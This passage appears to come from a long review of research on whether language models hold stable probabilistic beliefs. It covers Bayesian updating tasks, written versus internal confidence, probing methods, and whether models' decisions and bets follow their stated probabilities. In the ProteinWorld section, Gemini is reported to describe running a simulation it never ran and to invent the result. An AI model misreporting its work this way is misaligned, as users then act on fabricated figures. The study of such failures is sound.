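In separate chats, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the rates fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

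The first figure probably exaggerates the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted deviations of any size and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so random variation alone could produce a violation. Each threshold scenario had six questions, and so 15 pairs in which a violation could occur. In one pair of supposedly equivalent wordings, courts "block" or "strike down" a postal voting rule, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But none of this explains a jump from 30% to 60% for a less likely event.

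Filbry and colleagues infer that separate conversations share no lasting representation, since the models can apply the rules when they see their earlier answers. The single-chat result is harder to interpret. As with the 14 stock questions in one query, the model may have calculated its second answer from its first, or both answers may come from an opinion about the election that the model holds within that conversation.

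Reversing the order of the questions would help to separate these explanations. If Gemini answers the first question in a chat as it would in a separate chat, and then adjusts its second answer to fit, reversing the order should change which answer it adjusts.

| First question in the chat | Democrat | Non-Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win? | 50% | 50% |
| Will a non-Democrat win? | 45% | 55% |

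Two chats can each give coherent probabilities but differ on the chance of a Democratic victory because the questions came in a different order. If the model already had a stable belief, it would give the same probabilities in either order. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) provides some evidence that order matters. It repeats a 2019 experiment on people that includes a judgment about how likely nurses are to perform surgery. The two language models came close to the Bayesian posterior, but the order of the questions strongly affected the posteriors they gave.

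An experimenter could also change the model's earlier answer in the transcript from 50% to 30%. If the model then answered 70% to the second question, that would suggest it was matching the text, while an answer near 50% would suggest it was using something else.

A model's answers can also remain consistent with its earlier statements when its underlying belief has changed. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a guessing game in which the model secretly chooses a target and answers yes/no questions about it. If the model says yes to "Is it a mammal?" and then to "Does it swim?", the target could have been an otter throughout, or it could have changed from an otter to a seal between the questions. The paper calls such a change implicit inconsistency and tests for it by probing for the target at each turn.

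A model that matches its answer to an earlier one may still have a belief. A person who has never considered the election may form an opinion when first asked and rely on her memory of it afterwards. If a model does the same within a conversation, its opinion begins with its first answer and belongs only to that conversation, so it may form a different opinion in another.

### 20 Questions and ProteinWorld

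Filbry and colleagues then tested how models revise probabilities as evidence accumulates. A model played 20 Questions, trying to identify each of 40 target animals. After each reply, it estimated how well every animal on its current list fitted all the replies so far. They compared these estimates with a posterior built from the model's own answers about one animal and one question at a time.

For example, suppose a model gives an otter a 0.95 chance of a "yes" to "Does it swim?" and a 0.90 chance of a "yes" to "Does it eat meat?", and gives a capybara 0.90 and 0.05 for the same questions. If the two animals were equally likely at the start and both answers are "yes", multiplying each animal's probabilities gives 0.855 for the otter and 0.045 for the capybara, so the otter's posterior is 0.95. If the model instead rates each animal's overall fit with the answers, at 0.9 for the otter and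 0.3 for the capybara, the otter's posterior is only 0.75.

Multiplying assumes that the replies are independent once the animal is known. A model that doesn't know whether an animal is a forest species might reasonably give 0.5 to "Does it live in forests?" and 0.5 to "Does it live in trees?", but more than 0.25 to the answer being yes to both. A model's probabilities can therefore differ somewhat from the product and still be coherent.

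ProteinWorld avoids this difficulty by describing eight invented proteins, their properties, six possible experiments and all the relevant probability distributions in the prompt, so there is one correct posterior. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one property exactly. One small example has four equally likely proteins and a measured value of −1.4657. The value has a probability density of 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two, so the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354 / 0.366 = 0.967. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 with its reasoning mode off and 0.967 with it on.

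Filbry and colleagues measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over hypotheses of p × ln(p/q), where p is the correct posterior and q is the model's. It is zero when the two posteriors are equal. Gemma's answer without reasoning has a divergence of 0.32.

Without reasoning, all five models tested strayed far from the correct posterior within a few experiments in both tasks. The probability they assigned to the true answer ended more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian experimenter. With reasoning, their divergence from the correct posterior fell almost to zero in the simple ProteinWorld task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal experimenter throughout. Gemma also stayed mostly consistent over ten questions about animals. The remaining ProteinWorld errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut off by the token limit, and models often rechecked a correct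 result for thousands of tokens.

In the hard version, the likelihoods have no exact formula and require simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's posteriors in an example with four proteins.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
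| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini correctly identified that it needed a simulation, but it described running one and made up the result. When told not to simulate, it assigned zero probability to two proteins whose combined probability should be 42%. Bayesian updating can't correct that error, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. The reference used only 30,000, so it may account for some of the small remaining difference.

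### Is a posterior computed by code the model's own belief?

The model's program takes the prior and the likelihoods from the prompt, so its output depends on what the experimenters wrote and on whether the model translated it correctly into code. The output need not depend on anything the model believed beforehand.

People also calculate probabilities that they could not judge unaided. A doctor who works out a 16% chance of disease with a calculator can come to believe that figure. She shows that she believes it if she reassures the patient, orders a cheaper test, and would be surprised by a bad result. A calculated probability can therefore become a belief if the rest of a person's thinking starts to depend on it.

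ProteinWorld provides little evidence that models revise their probabilities as new evidence requires. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, on training models to update, describes a cycle in which each posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. In ProteinWorld, the prompt repeats the original prior and the full list of results at every step, so the model can calculate each posterior from scratch without keeping an opinion from one step to the next. A separate program uses the model's reported probabilities to choose the experiments, so good performance on the task shows that those probabilities are useful, but not that the model itself uses them.

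*BayesBench* (Samanta et al., 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from accumulating evidence, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of outcomes that depended on those facts. A test for the same gap in Gemini would let it compute the posterior, then take away the code tool and ask in the same chat for the likely result of the next experiment. If its answers followed from the posterior, the posterior would be functioning partly as a belief in that conversation.

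## Does the stated number match what is inside the model?

A posterior can guide a model's later answers only if the text of the conversation or the model's activations preserve it. When the analyst's model writes 0.70, it may be reading out a stored value or generating a plausible number as it generates any other text. Researchers try to tell which by comparing the written number with token probabilities, repeated answers and activations.

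### Three measures of confidence in one answer

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to choose an answer and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 10. They compared each rating with the probability of the chosen option's token. When both measures were averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt, their correlation was 0.48. Across individual questions within a combination, the correlation averaged only 0.135. The ratings therefore give some indication of which tasks are easy for a model, but little indication of which of its answers have a high token probability.

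*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found the same contrast in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Written confidence had a correlation of 0.086 with a probe's output. Recalibrating both measures separately for each model and type of question raised the correlation to 0.83, but mostly because some types of question are harder than others.

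One reason for the weak correlations is that the written numbers hardly vary. The Qwen models stated a confidence of at least 90 out of 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 answers. The written numbers are also too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), written confidence averaged 25 to 60 points higher than token probability on the same questions. Low variation may not be the only problem. Two noisy reports of one value should rank the questions similarly, but the Qwen models' numbers had a rank correlation of just 0.13 with their choices among five labels from "certain" to "no idea".

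Token probability is not a fixed standard either, because it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer the same and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence score. The ranking of the answers also changed. A correct answer had a higher token score than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the longer prompt. The figure for written confidence was 70%, so either measure can look better depending on which prompt the experimenter uses to measure token probability.

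This may help explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured confidence by asking a model whether a proposed answer was true and reading the probability it gave to "true". In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that chat models' written confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from their sampled answers, but other researchers found that token probabilities or sampled answers did better. There is little evidence on newer commercial models. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar trends in GPT-5.2's written and token probabilities, but on only 30 problems.

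Sampled answers can differ even more from written probabilities. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B wrote a distribution over 35 destinations for travellers leaving Indianapolis. When the researchers asked it 300 times for a single destination, it named only two different ones across all 300 answers. These results need not conflict if the model picks the likeliest destination every time. Picking the likeliest answer every time also makes repeated answers a poor source of forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested GPT-5 and four other models on future events. Forecasts based on the share of "Yes" in ten answers were much less accurate than written probabilities.

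The two measures also contain different information. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested how often three models were more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one. On mathematics, the figure was 81% for written confidence averaged over eight runs and 79% for agreement among eight runs. Combining both measures gave 84% with only two runs. Averaging over eight runs already removes much of the random variation, so most of the gain must come from differences between the measures. The measures could be reports of one credence, each distorted in its own way, or the results of two separate processes.

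### Several phrasings of one answer

Different phrasings of an answer split its token probability between them, as the synonyms of "Yes" showed earlier. This can change which answer seems most probable. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". Suppose a question asks what an office uses to write letters and offers two options, "computer" and "typewriter". The probabilities below are illustrative.

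| Text the model might write | Probability |
|---|---|
| "computer" | 0.20 |
| "PC" | 0.15 |
| "a computer" | 0.10 |
| "typewriter" | 0.25 |
| Anything else | 0.30 |

A program that compares only the two listed options picks "typewriter". But the three phrasings that mean a computer together have a probability of 0.45, so a computer is the more likely answer.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as the probability that unlisted synonyms take from the options, which is 0.25 in the example. According to the paper, competition can't change the choice if all unlisted texts together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the unlisted texts have 0.55 and the gap is 0.05.

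Nobody can list every phrasing of a longer answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sample 50 answers and group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The share of answers in a group estimates

P(meaning given question) = Σ P(text given question)

where the sum covers every text with that meaning. This solves the problem of phrasing, but the result is still the probability that the model will give an answer, not its confidence in that answer. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain that a model may have the task of reproducing a distribution of texts or of giving the best response, and that these tasks can call for different probabilities. They recommend asking for written probabilities instead.

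### What post-training changes

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then use post-training to make it follow instructions and hold conversations. In more than 650 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were mostly well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning. On questions where about 70% of a model's sampled answers agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time.

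Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this calibration to the log loss used in pretraining. If the answers that make up 70% of a model's samples were right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by making those answers less probable. Training should remove such an error if it is easy to correct, which requires the model to have information about its likely answer before it writes the first token. To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models that learned this easily were also better calibrated. When base models reasoned at length about mathematics, their final answers were harder to predict in advance and their calibration was poor.

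The add-on is some of the best evidence that a model has graded information before it answers, but this information is about its own future answers. Models also seem unable to report it without help. *SelfReflect* (2025) asked models to summarize the answers they considered possible and how likely each was. The models failed even with reasoning or extra training, and succeeded only when the prompt included a sample of their own answers.

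Post-training often damages calibration, but some methods damage it more than others. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one trained to imitate example conversations were better calibrated than a third, which was also trained to favour answers people preferred. Imitation training uses log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, while preference training does not reward them.

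Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the damage to token probabilities and written numbers, using six pairs of base and post-trained models and questions with four options. The table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over all four options and then over the six models.

| Measure of confidence | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
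|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an option is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Written percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The written percentages were poor even before post-training. Only one of the four options is correct, so an accurate set of percentages would average 25%. If the post-trained models' error of 0.61 is entirely overconfidence, their percentages averaged 86% and added up to about 340% across the four options.

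Post-trained models also assigned more confidence to an answer when it appeared in their own message than when it appeared in the user's. The difference averaged 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for written percentages and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". The experimenters placed every option, right or wrong, in both positions, so an answer's position was not evidence of whether it was right. Calibration was also worse when the answer seemed to be the model's own, so the extra confidence was not justified.

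### Reading a probability from activations

A simple probe takes h, the list of activations at the last token of a statement, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

An experimenter can estimate the probability that a statement is true from the model's activations by multiplying each activation by a weight, adding the products and a constant, and applying the logistic function to the total. For example, with two activations of 1.0 and 0.3, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −0.5, the total is 1.2 and the probability is 0.77. The experimenter chooses the weights and the constant to minimize the log loss on statements labelled true or false.

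As a result, the probe learns whatever best predicts the labels. If the true statements in its training set mention more famous cities, it may learn to detect fame. Even if it detects truth, the share of true statements in the training set affects the number. Suppose half of them were true, and the experimenter then retrained the probe on similar statements of which 90% were true. The ideal constant would rise by ln 9, or about 2.2, and the same activations would give 0.97 instead of 0.77, even though the language model itself had not changed.

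Comparing a probe with a program that sees only the words of the question helps show whether the probe detects more than the wording. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* made this comparison for probes that predicted whether a model's ten sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, probes of the early layers failed to beat simple word counts in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set. Probes of deeper layers did better. For the 7-billion-parameter base model and questions about popular subjects, the best probe could tell which question in a random pair had high disagreement and which had low 93% of the time, compared with 79% for word counts. Choosing the best of 21 depths may inflate the probe's score, but the activations seem to contain more information than the wording of the question.

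The written number may also accurately reflect a value inside the model while other activations hold better information about whether the answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments in which models computed a confidence value while writing an answer, stored it in nearby activations and retrieved it when they had to state a number. This stored value explained variation in the written number that token probabilities did not. However, the paper also describes experiments by Miao and Ungar, who found that written confidence and calibration correspond to directions at right angles in activation space.

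### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs of texts that answer the same question with "yes" and "no". It trains a probe to minimize

(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. The experimenters train the probe without labels showing which answers are true.

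But other properties besides truth also give opposite values to the two texts. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can get a low loss by tracking an arbitrary feature of the questions. They also added "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, and the method often detected the added word instead of whether the review was positive.

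### Graded belief stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, look for a wider pattern among a model's beliefs. Suppose a model gives equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris. They measure this fragility in five steps.

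1. A probe gives each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither. "Neither" is for statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk.
2. A statement counts as a belief if "true" is the most probable label. It counts as a disbelief if "false" is, and every other statement is a non-disbelief.
3. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs.
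4. For each belief P and each other non-disbelief x, another probe reads the activations for "Given x, P" and returns a probability of "true".
5. The graded stability of P is the share of these x for which that probability is above t.

If P stays above the threshold for 40 of 50 other statements, its stability is 0.8.

The tests covered 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability alone usually explained less than half of the variation in stability. After allowing for probability, the same statements still tended to be fragile in different models, with typical correlations between models of 0.23 to 0.31. Some of this agreement could arise because the models were tested with the same statements and probing method.

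In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements met all the coherence conditions exactly. Because even a tiny error counts as a failure, Dies and colleagues also calculated how far the probabilities were from the nearest coherent set. The typical distance was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions.

The stability scores are harder to interpret because the logic behind them treats "Given x, P" as neither true nor false when x is false, and the measure counts "neither" against P. Suppose P has a 0.6 probability of being true and 0.4 of being false, the threshold is 0.5, and x is an unrelated statement with a 0.7 probability of being true and 0.3 of being false. "Given x, P" is then true with a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so P falls below the threshold even though x is irrelevant to it. The ordinary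 conditional probability is still 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.6. A version of the measure that leaves out the "neither" cases gave scores much closer to 1. The two versions ranked beliefs similarly, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores. The labels are also still a problem, because the second probe was trained on conditional statements labelled according to the same logic.

Dies and colleagues then tested whether stability was related to behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and had a simulated user disagree three times. The model's confidence changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was typically only 1 to 3 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations. The changes included increases in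 confidence as well as decreases, so a larger change doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave up its answer.

### Neighbouring facts

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured something similar without probes. They selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Accuracy fell to 33.8% after they added misleading context. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed its answer when other speakers agreed on Jacob Palis.

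Their score for a fact combines the model's accuracy on the original question with its accuracy on m questions about related facts:

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Each p is the share of sampled answers that are correct. If a model is always right about Viana's post but is right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time on three related questions, its score is 1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3) = 0.71.

In the main tests, Xu and colleagues compared the top and bottom 35% of facts by this score, using only facts that the model had originally answered perfectly. When other speakers supplied misleading context, four models lost 11 to 19 points of accuracy on the high-scoring facts and 23 to 29 points on the low-scoring ones. Training on varied contexts reduced the fragility of newly learned facts by about 30%.

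This shows that agreement among repeated answers overstates how firmly a model holds them. But some of the changes may be reasonable, because agreement among several people is evidence if they are usually reliable. The score also measures whether the model is right about related facts, not whether it is consistent about them, so a model with a coherent but false account of Viana's career would get a low score.

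### A secret choice in 20 questions

In the guessing game from *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, the model's secret target was one of ten numbers or ten entities. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model there which item it had chosen, so the question didn't affect the game. The table shows the percentage of turns on which the reported choice changed, for models without a reasoning mode.

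| Model | Numbers | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed 1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

Nearly every game contained at least one change. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so sampling randomness is unlikely to be the main cause. Reasoning raised the rate for DeepSeek from 38% to 54% with numbers but lowered it from 38% to 27% with entities.

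The results suggest that these models worked out a suitable choice each time someone asked, rather than fixing one at the start. Models kept to their choice when it was written in the conversation. But the test relies on what the copy reports, which could differ from a choice that the activations still encode. A secret choice is also closer to an intention than to a belief about the world, so a model could fail this test and still have a stable credence in a rate cut.

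The researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its reported distribution over the ten numbers close to the first one it gave. The rate at which its reported choice changed fell from 37% to 14%, but every game still contained answers that contradicted one another, so the more stable choice did not control the model's other answers.

### Distributions over hidden states in small transformers

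The clearest evidence of probabilities inside a network is still the work of Shai and colleagues (2024) on small transformers. One of the processes these networks learned had three hidden states. An ideal observer's probabilities for the three states sum to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. As the observer sees more tokens, the point moves according to Bayes' rule, and the points for all possible sequences form an intricate repeating pattern. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle and recovered this pattern.

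A test with another process showed that the networks stored more than they needed to predict the next token. The process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the first was 0 or 1, but predicting the third requires remembering the first. The transformer's activations distinguished these two cases, although the full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined several layers.

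In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski and colleagues studied how small transformers compute these distributions. They found that the first attention layer, which combines information from earlier tokens, does a restricted form of Bayesian updating on many tokens in parallel, and that later layers refine the result.

Large language models use the same type of network and learn from the same kind of loss, so their training also rewards tracking hidden states that help predict text. But in the small-model experiments, the researchers knew the hidden states and could calculate the correct probabilities, which they used to fit their map. Nobody can do this for the texts that large models learn from. It is also unclear which hidden states would be relevant. For predicting the text of an article about the European Central Bank,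 the most useful ones may concern the writer, such as whether she is an economist who expects an interest rate cut, rather than the bank's decision. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could change the apparent writer while keeping the economic evidence the same. This should change a distribution over kinds of writer but not a credence about the decision.

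## Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Experimenters who can't identify a credence inside a large model can still observe its decisions. Suppose the analyst's model states a 0.70 probability of a rate cut but, in another session, recommends investments that pay off only if rates stay the same. The 0.70 may not describe what guided the recommendation, or the model may have relied on it and also weighed how bad each possible mistake would be. A test has to separate these explanations, even though nobody knows how much weight a model gives to different mistakes, or whether it gives them any.

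### Two conditions that assume no particular goals

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proposes two conditions that a stated probability must meet if it is the belief behind a decision. The first is that, among cases with the same stated probability, knowing the decision doesn't help predict the truth. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and, in separate sessions, diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. The condition is met if the disease is equally common in the 50 patients it diagnosed and the 50 it didn't.

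| Decision | Patients | Ill, if the condition holds | Ill, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses heart disease | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Does not diagnose it | 50 | 15 | 10 |

In the last column, 40% of the diagnosed patients are ill, compared with 20% of the others. The model's decisions must depend on some information about the patients that the figure of 30% leaves out.

The test works whatever the model's goals are. A cautious doctor might diagnose at 10% and a reluctant one only at 60%, but neither threshold helps to tell ill patients from healthy ones with the same stated probability, and nor does random variation in the choices. The stated probability also doesn't have to be accurate. If 60 of the 100 patients were ill, 30% would be a poor estimate, but the condition would still hold as long as each group contained 30 of the ill patients.

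The remaining assumption is that the value of a decision depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. Without it, any behaviour would be consistent with any stated belief. For example, a model that diagnosed everyone over 70 might prefer diagnosing older people and have no belief about whether they are ill. The paper counts any part of the decision process that carries information about illness as part of the belief.

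The second condition is that choices shift with the stated number. With two options, the share of patients diagnosed should not fall as the stated probability rises. The paper's experiments have three options, because the model can also defer. The researchers therefore give each option a weight from 0 to 1 for how much more valuable it is when the patient is ill than when she is healthy. They sort the answers into five groups by stated probability and average the weights of the choices in each group.

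Suppose diagnosing has a weight of 1, deferring 0.5 and ruling the disease out 0. A group with 10% diagnoses, 30% deferrals and 60% ruled out has an average of 0.25. If the next group has 30%, 40% and 30%, its average is 0.50, a rise of 0.25. The researchers search for the weights that maximise the smallest rise between neighbouring groups. If every set of weights makes the average fall between at least one pair of neighbouring groups, no goals of the permitted kind can explain the choices as responses to the stated numbers.

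The paper proves that these two conditions are all that such data can test. If both hold, a nearly rational decision maker who held the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. "Nearly rational" allows for some randomness and for aims other than maximizing expected value. Passing the test doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

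### Results on four medical tasks

The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The heart disease task used hospital records, and the diabetes task used a US health survey. The patients for fever and colic in children came from probability models that a paediatric expert had built. Each task had 200 patient descriptions, and the researchers asked every question five times. They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate sessions so that neither answer could influence the other.

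All 16 combinations of model and task violated the first condition in a statistical test. To measure the size of the violations, the researchers trained a program to predict illness from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the program's mean squared error.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
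|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18% | 10% | 22% | 15% |
| Colic | 6% | 7% | −3% | 11% |
| Fever | 0% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 6% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

The paper describes the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, but a small percentage reduction in error can correspond to a substantial difference in illness rates between patients. In the example with illness rates of 40% and 20%, adding the decision reduces the squared error from 0.21 to 0.20, about 5%. A 22% reduction would require a gap of about 43 percentage points between the two rates. However, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was entirely above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. The evidence of a substantial violation is therefore strongest for heart disease and for Llama, and weak for the other models on fever and diabetes.

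Poor calibration does not explain the violations. The researchers adjusted the stated probabilities to fit the observed illness rates without changing their order, and the measured violation grew in 15 of the 16 combinations. This kind of adjustment can't be expected to help, because if every 30% becomes 45%, the same patients still share a number, and the decision still separates those among them who are ill from those who are not. The adjustment can also merge neighbouring numbers, which discards information.

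The models did better on the second condition. Choices clearly shifted with the stated probability in nine combinations, and in six others the data were consistent with no shift between some of the groups. Only Llama's choices about fever clearly shifted in the wrong direction. Llama's choices about colic shifted the most, with a smallest rise of 0.27, but they also reflected information that its stated probabilities lacked. So a stated probability can be closely related to a model's decisions without including everything they depend on.

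The researchers also told the models they would be scored by squared error, which gives a forecaster a reason to state her real estimate. This changed Llama's probabilities by 0.22 on a typical question, more than twice as much as they usually varied when the researchers repeated the original prompt. The other models' probabilities changed about as much as they did between repetitions.

### Bets on the wrong side of the market

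Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, used bets instead of diagnoses. They chose Metaculus forecasting questions that opened after the models' training data ended. They measured the confidence of seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from token probabilities or from numbers the models wrote. They then told the models the market's probability and asked them to bet to maximize either expected money or the expected logarithm of money.

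The best bet depends on the difference between the bettor's probability and the market's. The last column gives the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of the bettor's money.

| Bettor's probability of "Yes" | Market's probability | Better side | Stake, as a share of her money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | Yes | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | No | 12.5% |

In the second row, she should bet on "No" even though she thinks "Yes" is more likely, because the market underprices "No". Someone who maximizes expected money should choose the same side but stake as much as the rules allow.

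Each model chose the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side in most cases. When the task was to maximize the logarithm of money, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet implied by their own probabilities than betting nothing would have been. Most of the models bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so a general inability to size bets does not fully explain this result.

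The market's probability is evidence that the models did not have when they stated their confidence. A sensible bettor who estimates 0.70 might move to 0.75 after seeing a market price of 0.80. She should then bet less, but still on "No", so updating on the price explains small stakes better than it explains bets on the wrong side. A simpler explanation is that some models bet on the outcome they consider more likely and ignore the price, which would produce the wrong bet in the second row of the table.

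Each model tended to bet on the same side whether it was maximizing money or the logarithm, with a correlation of roughly 0.85 to 0.90 between the two sets of choices. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models acted consistently, but not in line with their stated beliefs. The bets could come from a stable credence that differs from the stated confidence, or from a fixed rule that uses the price but no credence.

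The researchers also tested whether models defend an answer more often when they are more confident in it. After each answer, a simulated user said it was wrong. A score of 1 means higher confidence always went with a higher rate of keeping the answer, and −1 means the reverse. With confidence measured by token probabilities, the average scores across four sets of questions were 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 for Llama. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored −0.89, meaning it gave up answers more readily when it was more confident in them.

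### One number behind sixteen answers

These experiments compare a decision with one measurement of confidence. Smolin and Wilder instead infer a single hidden number from many answers at once. They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains.

| Domain | Unknown event | Plain decision |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from a US health survey | The patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to recommend screening |
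| Games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden werewolves | A particular player is a werewolf | Whether to vote to eliminate that player |
| Survey experiments in social science | Condition A produces a higher average result than condition B | Which condition to test further |

Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model had to state a probability as a number, as a choice among five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In one, it had to make a decision with no stated rule. In the other twelve, it had to make a decision under a stated rule. The rule was a probability threshold, a bet, or a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error, with four versions of each.

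Each set contained rules with the same probability threshold. Suppose the model's credence that a kidney patient has the disease is p. In one prompt, the model is told to screen the patient if p is at least 33.3%. In another, it is told that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. The expected loss is then 2p without screening and 1 − p with screening, so screening is better when p exceeds one third. In a third, the model is offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. The bet's expected value is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is also positive when p exceeds one third.

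| Credence in disease | Meets the 33.3% threshold? | Expected cost of screening | Expected cost of not screening | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.40 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |

A model that follows the instructions and maximizes expected value should therefore give the same answer to all three prompts. In general, a bet that wins r points for every point at risk has a threshold of 1/(r + 1). The other sets used r values of 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

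Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number z. Written probabilities scatter around it, and the chance of choosing "screen" or "accept the bet" in response to prompt j is

log-odds of choosing it = α(j) + β(j) × log-odds of z

Here α(j) and β(j) are fixed for each prompt, and β(j) must be positive, so a higher z always makes the choice more likely. The model chooses the option half of the time when the log-odds of z equal −α(j)/β(j), its decision threshold for that prompt. With a larger β(j), the probability of choosing the option changes more sharply around the threshold. If the threshold is at z = 1/3 and β(j) is 3, the model would choose to screen 11% of the time at a z of 0.20, 50% at 0.33 and 89% at 0.50.

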